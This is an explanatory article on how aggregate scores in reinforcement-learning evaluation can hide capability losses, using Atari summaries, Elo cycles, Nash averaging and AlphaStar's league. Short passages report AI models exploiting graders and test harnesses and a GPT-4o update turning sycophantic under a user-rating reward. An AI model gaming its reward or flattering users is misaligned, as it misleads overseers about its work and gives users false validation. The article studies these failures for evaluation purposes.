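# When an aggregate score rises while a specific capability falls: Goodhart's law in reinforcement-learning evaluation

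## What does it mean for a score to rise while a capability falls?

A higher score does not always mean a better AI system, although people who build or study these systems usually judge them by one number, such as average accuracy on a test, and assume that it does. Suppose a test has 900 routine tasks and 100 rare ones. A round of training raises accuracy on the routine tasks from 80% to 86% but lowers accuracy on the rare tasks from 70% to 40%. Overall accuracy still rises, from 79% to 81.4%.

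| | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 720 (80%) | 774 (86%) |
| Rare | 100 | 70 (70%) | 40 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 790 (79.0%) | 814 (81.4%) |

The average rises by 2.4 points because the new version solves 54 more routine tasks and 30 fewer rare ones, but the bottom row shows only the net gain. The test is not at fault, since it contains both kinds of task, the marking is correct, and 81.4% is the true average. Whether the new version is better depends on what the rare tasks are. The loss may not matter if they are misspelt queries, but if they are questions about dangerous drug combinations, the old version is better.

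### Rewards, proxies and slices

In reinforcement learning, a system tries an action and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high reward become more likely. For a chess program, an action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions, and in most current work it is a neural network.

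For a language model, the action is a piece of text, and the reward commonly comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and its output is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the answer is right, for instance by running the code that the language model wrote. The base model is the language model before the reinforcement learning under discussion.

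A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimise or report in place of what they want. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the model learns from preference data that captures only part of what people value.

Evaluation adds another proxy, the aggregate score, which is one number that summarises results over many tasks, opponents or people. Examples include average accuracy and win rate, which is the share of games that a system wins or the share of side-by-side comparisons in which judges prefer its answer. The reward and the aggregate score may be the same quantity, as when developers train a game-playing program to win and then report how often it wins. If they differ, a loss can arise in two ways. Training can push the policy away from a skill that the reward doesn't measure, and developers can then pick the wrong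 version because the aggregate score doesn't measure that skill either.

A slice is a subset of evaluation items that share a property, such as a skill, a topic, an opponent or a group of users. The 100 rare tasks form a slice. A slice can also be a single test item. If the newer version solves that item less reliably than the older one, the change is called an item-level regression.

### Goodhart's law

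Trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a paper on British monetary policy, given at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976, and one of its bibliographies identifies Goodhart's paper as the first reference to the law. Some writers date the sentence to 1984 because the paper appeared again that year in a book, *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984).

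The regularities Goodhart had in mind linked the money supply to incomes and inflation. Central banks could not set inflation directly, so in the early 1970s they picked whichever measure of money had the most stable past relationship with it and set targets for that measure. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account in Goodhart's voice reposted by an anonymous blog on central banking, adds that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. It calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

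The version most people now quote came later. Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), writing about audit in British universities, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge academic who traced the successive versions, considers Strathern's more succinct and more general.

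The two wordings are not equivalent, and the older one is more exact here because Goodhart was describing a relationship between two quantities. Suppose that, across many past systems, those with a higher average on the 1,000 tasks also did better on the rare ones, so the average was a fair guide to performance on the rare tasks. Once someone trains systems to raise the average, or selects systems by it, that relationship can break down, even though the average still accurately summarizes performance across all 1,000 tasks.

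Neither wording gives a mechanism. *New paper* (2018), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states that the law has at least four variants. Goodhart's "tend to" is also much weaker than Lambert's slogan that optimising a proxy hard enough always breaks it, and formal results on when the adage holds need assumptions that it leaves out. In a contrary case from Lambert's own lecture, a stage of training on human preferences improved the mathematics, coding and instruction-following of Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, along with its chat style. Pressure on a proxy is therefore a reason to check for a loss, but whether one has occurred has to be measured.

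### Hidden regression, defined

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, supplies a definition precise enough to apply. Describe a model by a vector of capabilities

$$\mathbf{c} = (c_1, \dots, c_K),$$

where each $c_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures performance on one held-out test, meaning a test whose items played no part in training. A training strategy $s$ changes the vector by $\boldsymbol{\delta}_s$, so that the model afterwards stands at $\mathbf{c} + \boldsymbol{\delta}_s$. Now choose a target $k^*$ (the number that developers track), a set $\mathcal{P}$ of protected capabilities (those that must not get worse), and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The strategy causes a hidden regression if

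$$\delta_s^{k^*} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \delta_s^{j} < -\epsilon \ \text{ for at least one } j \in \mathcal{P}.$$

In the opening example, the target is the average and the protected capability is accuracy on the rare tasks. The average rose by 0.024, while accuracy on the rare tasks fell by 0.30. The drop is six times the tolerance of 0.05, so this is a hidden regression.

When the changes are smaller, the verdict depends on the tolerance. In Lin's example, an AI agent that runs training experiments by itself has a model generate sixteen candidate answers per problem instead of four, to keep the good ones for training. First-try accuracy rises by 0.06, the diversity of solutions falls by 0.04, and accuracy on hard cases falls by 0.01. If both falling quantities are protected, a tolerance of 0.02 flags the loss of diversity but not the drop in accuracy on hard cases, and a tolerance of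 0.05 flags neither.

Small losses also add up. Lin shows that if a protected capability drops by $\mu$ on average in each round that improves the target, the expected drop after $T$ such rounds is $\mu T$. With an average drop of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.05, a typical round is within tolerance, but the expected drop after ten rounds is 0.10. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one may therefore miss a regression that a comparison with the first version would reveal.

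The weak point of the definition is the set $\mathcal{P}$, because someone has to name the protected capabilities in advance. Lin concedes that a loss on anything outside the set will go undetected. The word "hidden" is also a little loose, since the formula doesn't depend on which scores a team checks. A team that tracks one number will miss a fall that it would find in the same data by reading every $c_k$.

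In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3 Next, a language model with 80 billion parameters, further on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%, which the paper classes as "major", its label for falls of between 10% and 20%. These are percentages of the starting model's own scores, not percentage points, so Lin's tolerance would need converting before anyone applied it here.

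The same model's verbosity score fell by 4.3%, but it is less clear that this drop is a regression. Thede and colleagues grant that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application, and a lawyer may well prefer the shorter answer. Benchmarks alone can't determine what belongs in $\mathcal{P}$, because that is partly a judgement about users. The models in this study were trained by imitating example answers or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Neither method is reinforcement learning in the sense above. The case therefore shows that the pattern occurs in large language models, but not how much reinforcement learning adds to it.

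### Four problems that resemble it

*Exploiting a faulty reward.* A policy can sometimes earn reward without doing the task because the reward is flawed. Lambert gives examples of models that exploit graders, tools and test harnesses (the code that runs and scores an attempt) instead of solving the problem. This can cause a hidden regression if the tracked score comes from the same faulty grader, because the score rises while the policy stops doing the task. But a policy that never had the skill can also exploit a grader, and then no capability has fallen. A hidden regression can also happen without a faulty grader. In the 900/100 example, the reward could check every task correctly.

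Overfitting to test items means that a system learns particular questions instead of the skill they are meant to sample. Lambert distinguishes this from over-optimisation, in which the policy does get better at the proxy, even on fresh data, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Overfitting can raise the aggregate score when test questions leak into the training data, and it can lower a specific capability if memorised answers displace a more general method. Lin's requirement of held-out tests prevents overfitting through leaks, if the tests really are held out. The usual remedy for overfitting, a new test with fresh questions, does not help with the 900/100 loss, because a test with the same proportions would again give a score of about 81.4%.

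Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a network learns task A, then trains on task B and gets worse at A. It is probably the most direct route to a hidden regression, because the developer tracks B while A still matters. Performance can also fall without a switch of task. Training on a fixed mixture of tasks can favour some at the expense of others, and Lin reports models that deteriorated on a fixed distribution of programming problems with no change of data or objective. That regression was not hidden, because the score that collapsed was the one being tracked. Thede and colleagues use "forgetting" for any harmful systematic drift from the starting model, which would include nearly every hidden regression. The narrower sense is more useful here because it identifies the switch of task as the cause.

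*A weakness that predates training.* Suppose the system solved 40% of the rare tasks before training and still solved 40% afterwards. That may be a serious defect, but it is not a regression, because the score did not change. An evaluation of only the finished system cannot distinguish the two, since it would show 86% on one row and 40% on the next in either case. Telling them apart requires a score for the earlier version. Lin's evidence has this problem. The trained models with 7 billion parameters solved almost none of the non-English prompts, but neither did an untrained model with 32 billion, and the comparison omits the smaller model's score before training. The results are good evidence that gains on the training distribution carried over poorly, but they do not establish that an ability fell.

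### Gaming and accident

Developers can also raise a score on purpose without improving the product. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates chatbots by having visitors compare answers from two of them and vote. In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which placed it second. According to Lambert, the rating belonged to "an experimental chat version" tuned for the leaderboard's voters, with long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The model that Meta released under the same name behaved differently and ranked far down the leaderboard when it was later rated. This was not strictly a hidden regression, because these were two different models and nothing shows that either had lost an ability it once had.

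An update to GPT-4o in the same month caused a loss that nobody intended, as far as the published account goes. OpenAI shipped the update to the model, then one of those behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and rolled it back on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic, validating nearly anything users wrote. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's post-mortem, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal overpowered the primary rewards during reinforcement learning. (Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning moves whichever objective is easiest to move.) The new version looked good on offline benchmarks and did better in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Expert testers reported that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. In Lin's notation, the quality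 that suffered was missing from both $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathbf{c}$.

Intent matters mainly because it affects which remedy will work. The leaderboard's operators changed their policies after the Llama 4 episode, and requiring the ranked model to be the released model works fairly well against that kind of gaming. That rule would not have helped with GPT-4o, where the scores were for the released model but OpenAI had no score for the behaviour that went wrong.

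## How can the average over a fixed set of tasks hide a loss?

In the example of 900 routine and 100 rare tasks, unlike the GPT-4o case, the test did record the loss, but averaging removed it. To see how, split a test into slices and let $w_i$ be the share of all tasks that fall in slice $i$, so that the weights add up to 1. If $a_i$ is accuracy on slice $i$, overall accuracy is $A = \sum_i w_i a_i$. As long as the weights stay fixed, it changes by

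$$\Delta A = \sum_i w_i \, \Delta a_i .$$

In the example this gives 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 30 = 2.4 points. (The formula fails if the weights move as well, as they do when a win rate covers a changing set of opponents.)

Now suppose that one slice of weight $w$ falls by $d$ points while the other tasks gain $g$ points on average. The overall score rises if $(1-w)g > wd$, which means

$$g > \frac{wd}{1-w}.$$

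With $w = 0.1$ and $d = 30$, the break-even gain is 3.33 points, so a gain of 3.4 points on the other tasks is enough to hide a 30-point fall. A loss on a smaller slice is easier to hide. If accuracy on a slice with 1% of the tasks fell from 70% to zero, a gain of just over 0.7 points on the other tasks would hide it.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, which limits how large a loss a gain can hide. If accuracy on the routine tasks were already 98%, it could rise by at most 2 points, which would offset a fall of at most 18 points on the rare ones. Video game scores often have no practical upper limit, so a gain on one game can outweigh almost any loss on the others.

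### Atari scores and four ways to summarise them

Atari games are the standard suite for testing agents that learn from reward. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. The program receives the screen image and chooses joystick moves, and its reward is usually the change in the game's score. Many papers use the same 57 games.

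Researchers normally train a new network from scratch on each game, using the same algorithm and settings for every game. A lower score on one game therefore means the new algorithm learns that game less well, not that a network has forgotten it.

Raw scores can't be averaged sensibly. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, points out that scores in Pong run from −21 to 21 and those in Chopper Command from 0 to 999,900, so Chopper Command would dominate. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score,

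$$z = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}},$$

which is 0 for random play and 1 for the human reference player. In the reference scores listed by *Atari-5* (2022), random play earns 1.72 points in Breakout and the human 30.5, so an agent with 300 points has a normalised score of 10.4.

This formula also determines how much a point counts in each game. Another 100 points would add 3.5 to the normalised score in Breakout but only 0.002 in Asteroids, where the human scores about 47,400. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, describe the human reference as a beginner's level and find that human world records have a median of 44 on this scale and a mean of 993.

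Four summaries of the normalised scores are common:

- The mean is the ordinary average over games.
- The median is the middle score once the games are in order, or the average of the two middle scores if the number of games is even.
- The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half, after removal of the lowest quarter and the highest quarter.
- The capped mean counts any score above 1 as 1 and any score below 0 as 0, and then averages.

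Here is an invented agent on eight games, before and after a change to its algorithm.

| Game | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |
| After | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3 | 9 |

| | Mean | Median | IQM | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.49 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| After | 2.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.74 |

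The agent now plays games A and B no better than a random player, yet three of the four summaries rise. The mean rises mostly because of game H, whose gain adds 0.50, while the losses on A and B together subtract only 0.11. The IQM rises because it leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, which already included A and B, so their fall doesn't affect it. If game C had also dropped to zero, the IQM would have fallen to 0.88, but the median would still have been 1.1.

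Only the capped mean falls. Games E to H were already above 1 before the change, so their gains don't count toward it, and the small gains on C and D don't offset the losses on A and B.

### What the mean and the median have missed

The paper that introduced the Atari suite contains a case like game H. Bellemare and colleagues compared five agents that used the same learning algorithm but encoded the screen or the console's memory in different ways. One encoding, LSH, had by far the best average, and they attribute its lead entirely to the game Zaxxon. They normalised scores by the range that very simple policies achieve, such as pressing one button throughout. In Zaxxon the best of those policies earned 2 points and LSH earned 3,365, so LSH's normalised score for that game was over a thousand. But LSH was significantly worse than another encoding, BASS, on 36 games and better on only 17.

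Human normalisation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *The Reactor* (Gruslys, Dabney and colleagues, 2017) notes that the mean normalised score gives extra weight to games that computers play well and humans play badly. It also says that ten high-scoring games, including Breakout, can explain more than half of the variance between algorithms.

They object that the median can miss progress on hard games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to explore many rooms and collect keys before earning much, and for years most agents scored close to nothing. Typical medians lie between 1 and 2.5, where 1 is human level, and both 0 and 2,500 points on this game are below human level. An algorithm that earns 2,500 points there therefore gets the same median as one that earns none, if their other scores are equal, so the median also hides a fall from 2,500 to 0.

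Gruslys and colleagues propose ranking the algorithms on each game and averaging the ranks, which gives every game equal weight. This reverses the order of two agents in one of their comparisons. Rainbow, an earlier agent, has a higher median than the longest-trained version of their own agent, Reactor (2.31 against 2.30), but Reactor has the better mean rank (3.47 against 3.63). However, ranks don't reflect the size of a loss. In the eight-game example, the new version would rank first on six games and second on two, so it would look like a clear improvement.

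Fan recommends reporting the mean and the median together because they serve different purposes. Reporting both is better than reporting either alone, but it wouldn't have revealed the loss in the eight-game example, where the mean and the median both rise.

### The case for the interquartile mean

The IQM's main advantage is that it is more reliable when there are few runs. Two training runs of the same algorithm on the same game can end with very different scores, and most papers have only 3 to 10 runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples to see what a typical paper would have reported. The median varied so much between samples that they estimated it needs 50 to 100 runs, which is impractical for most groups. The IQM had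 much narrower confidence intervals for the same number of runs, and a few enormous scores don't distort it as they do the mean.

Zeros on nearly half the games would leave the median unchanged but would pull the interquartile mean (IQM) down sharply. However, the IQM still discards the bottom quarter of the scores, so on the 57-game suite, an algorithm's scores on its 14 worst games could all fall to zero without changing the IQM.

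Agarwal and colleagues recommend the optimality gap alongside the IQM. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a score of 1. When no score is negative, it equals one minus the capped mean. In their re-analysis of published algorithms on 55 games, the algorithms' ranking depended on the summary statistic. Newer algorithms usually looked better by the median and IQM, but their optimality gaps suggested that they were worse on games below human level. If so, part of the field's measured progress came with losses on the games where agents were already weak.

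### Agent57 and the worst games

In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) set out to raise scores on the games where earlier agents did worst. Agent57, built at DeepMind, was the first agent to score above the human reference on all 57 games. The paper compares it with MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game, and with two earlier agents it builds on, R2D2 and Never Give Up (NGU).

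| | R2D2 | NGU | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,622% | 3,422% | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 1,936% | 1,360% | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Capped mean | 94.3% | 95.1% | 89.9% | 100% |
| 5th percentile | 50.3% | 64.1% | 0.03% | 116.7% |
| Games above human | 52 | 51 | 51 | 57 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median of the four and the lowest capped mean. It scores 27,469% on Beam Rider, a shooting game, and no better than random play on Venture. It was below human level on six games. Even if it had scored zero on all six, raising them to 100% would add only 10.5 points to a mean of 5,662. Its capped mean is 10.1 points short of 100%, equivalent to 5.7 games at zero, so MuZero failed almost completely on those six games.

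MuZero and Agent57 are separate designs, so comparing them shows what an average can hide but not that anything got worse. The step from R2D2 to NGU is closer to a regression, because Badia and colleagues describe NGU as built on R2D2. NGU adds a second reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helps in games like Montezuma's Revenge. In Surround, a game about trapping an opposing snake, R2D2 scored optimally and NGU did about as well as random play. Trapping the snake earns a point but returns the player to the familiar starting position, whereas wandering keeps producing new situations. Agent57 uses separate networks to predict the two kinds of reward, which brought the Surround score back to nearly optimal.

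The capped mean rose from 94.3% to 95.1% between R2D2 and NGU despite this loss. The loss on Surround lowered it by about 1.75 points (one game in 57), but gains on other games below human level raised it by about 2.5. Capping prevents gains above human level from offsetting losses below it, but the break-even rule still applies to scores under the cap.

Losses above the cap don't affect the capped mean. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives scores for MEME, a successor to Agent57, at two points in training. Between 200 million and 1 billion frames of play, its score on Beam Rider fell from about 68,500 to 51,900, a drop several times larger than the reported spread, while its scores on Alien and Amidar roughly doubled. By the reference scores in *Atari-5*, Beam Rider went from 4.1 to 3.1 times the human level, and the capped mean counts both as 1. Whether this matters depends on whether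 human level is the goal. World records far exceed the reference player's scores, so a cap of 1 seems low.

How researchers score each game can also hide a loss. Badia and colleagues report the highest average each agent reached at any time in training, so a skill an agent gained and later lost still appears at its peak. Toromanoff and colleagues instead recommend averaging scores over 100 consecutive episodes at fixed points in training.

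### Performance profiles

Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing the whole distribution of scores as a curve, called a performance profile. For $M$ games with $N$ training runs each, where $x_{m,n}$ is the normalised score of run $n$ on game $m$, the profile at a threshold $\tau$ is the fraction of runs that score above it:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

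The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Bellemare and colleagues drew a similar curve in 2012 from one average score per game. The newer version uses every run, which removes a bias and usually gives a steadier curve.

In the eight-game example, the fraction of games above 0.3 falls from 8/8 to 6/8, and the fraction above 0.95 rises from 4/8 to 5/8. The two curves cross, so the new version is better on some games and worse on others. Published agents show the same pattern. In the re-analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, the agent IQN looks better than Rainbow at thresholds of 2 and above, and worse below 2.

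But a profile doesn't show which game earned which score. Suppose that game A had risen from 0.4 to 2 while game G fell from 2 to 0.4, with the other six unchanged. The profile would stay the same, and so would the mean, median, IQM and capped mean, because they too depend only on the list of scores. Finding this loss takes a table with a row for each game. Agarwal and colleagues consider such tables overwhelming for more than a few tasks, which is a fair complaint but not a reason to leave them out.

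### Losses inside a single game

A game's score is also a total, over different stages of play, so it too could hide a loss. Within a game, a single network learns all the stages, and training on one can damage performance on another. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested for this in two ways in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*.

The first was an experiment they named Memento. In Montezuma's Revenge, a version of Rainbow with an added exploration reward stopped improving at about 6,600 points, even with more training. They left that agent unchanged and trained a second one that began every episode from the position where the first had stopped. It reached as many as 14,500 points. Because the two agents shared no parameters, training the second on later rooms could not worsen the first's performance in earlier ones.

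Across the whole suite, this arrangement improved a standard Rainbow agent's scores on 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. Doubling a single agent's training time gave a median gain of 3.3%, and doubling its network's capacity gave 7.4%, so neither explains much of the effect.

They also divided games into segments by the score so far, trained the network on one segment, and measured how its prediction errors changed on the others. The network predicts future reward, and the agent uses those predictions to choose its moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors on all the others. In Breakout, training on later segments harmed predictions for earlier ones more than the reverse. In Pong, however, training on one segment generally reduced errors everywhere, and Qbert was similar except for its opening segment.

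This is good evidence that interference limits learning within a game, but less direct evidence of a hidden regression. Fedus and colleagues measured prediction errors for each segment, not how well the agent played it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must also get through the early rooms to reach the later ones, so damage to early play holds down the total score and shows up as a plateau. A loss would be easier to hide in a test with independent parts, where points gained on one part can offset points lost on another.

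### What current papers report

Reporting has improved since 2021. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) follow most of Agarwal and colleagues' recommendations. They compared BBF, a strong single-network agent, with a group of five networks that pool their predictions, using 26 Atari games and about two hours of play per game. They report an IQM with a 95% confidence interval, a performance profile, and each agent's average score and spread over five runs on every game.

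The group of networks has a higher IQM than BBF, 0.96 to 0.84, but its average score is lower on 11 of the 26 games. On Kangaroo, the score falls from BBF's 1.77 times the human level to 0.82, and on Breakout from 11.7 to 6.4. The main text gives the number of games on which the group did better, but readers have to look in the appendix to find where it did worse.

Five runs are too few to settle most of these cases. The fall on Kangaroo is smaller than the spread between either agent's runs, so it may be chance. On Kung Fu Master, the average fell from about 19,000 points to 13,800, a drop more than twice the spread between either agent's runs.

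## What does an average win rate leave out?

A win rate is an average over opponents, which often change between measurements, unlike the 57 Atari games. A program on a public game server plays whoever is online, and a program in training usually plays other programs that are also changing. A program's win rate can rise because the program plays better or because it meets weak opponents more often.

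### When the mix of opponents changes

Suppose an agent plays half its games against strong opponents and half against weak ones. After more training it wins slightly less often against both groups, but weak opponents now make up 80% of its games.

| Opponents | Share of games before | Win rate before | Share of games after | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 40% | 20% | 38% |
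| Weak | 50% | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| All | 100% | 65% | 100% | 78% |

The overall win rate rises by 13 points although the agent has become worse against everyone. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Write $w_i$ and $a_i$ for the old share of games and win rate against group $i$, and $w_i'$ and $a_i'$ for the new ones. Then

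$$\Delta A = \sum_i w_i'(a_i' - a_i) + \sum_i (w_i' - w_i)\,a_i .$$

The first sum is the effect of worse play, −2 points. The second is the effect of the new mix, 0.3 × 90 − 0.3 × 40 = 15 points.

Unlike the new version in the example of 900 routine and 100 rare tasks, this one has not improved at anything, so there is no trade-off to consider. A developer who controls the schedule can correct the comparison by keeping the old 50/50 mix, with which the new version would win 63% of its games, two percentage points fewer than before. Developers usually can't control the schedule on a public server. Many servers also match players of similar strength, which pushes everyone's win rate towards 50% and hides improvements as well as declines.

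### Elo ratings and cycles

Rating systems try to solve this by taking the opponent's strength into account. The best known is the one Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player $i$ has a rating $r_i$, and the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}} .$$

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. After each game, a player's rating changes by $K(S - \hat p)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K is commonly 16 or 32, so beating a much weaker player adds almost nothing. In the example above, if the opponents' ratings stay fixed, the agent's results against strong opponents imply a drop of about 15 points, and its results against weak opponents imply a drop of about 36. Its overall Elo rating would fall by an amount between the two, showing a loss that isn't visible in the win rate.

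Rating each player with a single number works only if that number is enough to describe who beats whom. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same Elo rating. Elo therefore predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing, even though rock always beats scissors, scissors always beats paper, and paper always beats rock.

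They also give the exact condition for Elo to work. Write $L_{ij}$ for the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$. Under Elo, $L_{ij}$ is proportional to $r_i - r_j$, and these differences cancel around any three players:

$$L_{ij} + L_{jk} + L_{ki} = 0 .$$

If real results violate this for any three players, no set of ratings can reproduce them. Results between Go programs do violate it. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to published results for eight Go programs, including Zen and two variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One variant had a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other had a policy network, which proposes moves.

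| Result | Actual | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) beats AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

In two of the three pairings, the player with the higher Elo rating loses more often than it wins. The policy variant has the highest rating of the three, yet it loses 70% of its games against the value variant. A developer who replaced the value variant with the policy variant would see the rating rise and might never notice that the new variant usually loses to the old one.

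The last column comes from an extension that gives each player two more numbers, $c_{i1}$ and $c_{i2}$, and bases the prediction on $r_i - r_j + c_{i1}c_{j2} - c_{i2}c_{j1}$. The extra term changes sign when the players swap places, so it can represent a cycle. The close fit is not strong evidence for the extension, because it uses up to 24 numbers to describe at most 28 pairings among eight players. Still, it gets the direction of all three results right, which no single rating per player could.

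### Duplicated opponents and Nash averaging

A rating also depends on who else is in the pool. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a probability of about 99%, so all three have an average win rate of 50%. Adding an exact copy of C raises B's average to 66% and lowers A's to 34%, although nobody plays any differently. Anyone who wanted B to look good could enter more copies of C. The same thing happens by accident when a test contains many tasks that measure nearly the same skill.

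Their solution, Nash averaging, chooses the weights with an imaginary game. Two players each pick a mix of agents, such as half A and half B, and each player's payoff is the expected log-odds that their mix beats the other's. A mix is an equilibrium if no other mix beats it on average. Several mixes may qualify, so the method uses the most evenly spread one (formally, the one with the greatest entropy), which is unique. An agent's score is its average log-odds of winning against that mix.

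With A, B and C, the equilibrium mix gives each agent a third of the weight, and all three score zero. After the copy of C arrives, the two copies share C's third, with a sixth each, and everyone still scores zero. The method works for tasks too, with one person choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks on which those agents do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found the human player tied for first place. They concluded that the suite contained too many games that suited the agents. (This was two years before Agent57.)

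Nash averaging can miss regressions. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium mix consists of that agent alone, so everyone's score depends only on results against it. An agent could get much worse against any other opponent without its score changing. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly objects that the method may judge agents on only a few of the available tasks and gives evaluators no way to mark some tasks as more important.

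The weights can also change abruptly. In one example from Balduzzi and colleagues, a tiny change in the results moves the equilibrium from an even split between two agents to a single agent. Adding a new version of a system to the pool can therefore change the weights, so the old and new scores would be averages over different opponents, as in Simpson's paradox. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user and depends on having a diverse set of agents and tasks.

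*Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging rediscovered and generalised an older voting method called maximal lotteries. It also warns that later extensions to games with more players do not always keep the protection against copies.

### How self-play forgets

Cycles matter in training as well as in evaluation. In self-play, a program improves by playing against its current self. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the company's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, uses rock-paper-scissors to show how such training can go in circles. An agent that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, beating its latest opponent each time without making any progress.

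A standard remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against all its past versions equally. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared it with ordinary self-play and two other schemes in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They measured each agent's Elo rating against a separate set of test opponents, and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

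| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, the hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Ordinary self-play leads fictitious self-play by 376 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 90%. But its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions is 46%, compared with about 70% for the other training methods. An agent wins 50% of its games against an identical copy of itself, so 46% suggests that later training made it slightly worse against that past version. This is only modest evidence of a decline, because the lowest of many noisy win rates will tend to look low by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 46% and about 70%. These runs used one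 map and one match-up, so they may not represent the full game.

Fictitious self-play does poorly on Elo partly because it wastes games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar's designers instead chose a past opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with probability proportional to

$$\left(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\right)^p ,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. With $p = 1$, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues give the reason directly: in a game with many cycles, pursuing the average win rate may produce a policy that is easy to exploit. A rare but strong counter-strategy hardly affects an average over all opponents.

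They also added agents whose job was to find weaknesses. The resulting league had three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, one for each of the game's three races, played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past players, the hardest most often. The rest were against past exploiters and against old versions they could no longer beat.
- Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. Once they won more than 70% of games against all three, or ran out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and they started again from a policy that imitated human players.
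- League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

In the simplified tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Training against specialists therefore improved the average too. The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players, and its final agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. The main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit.

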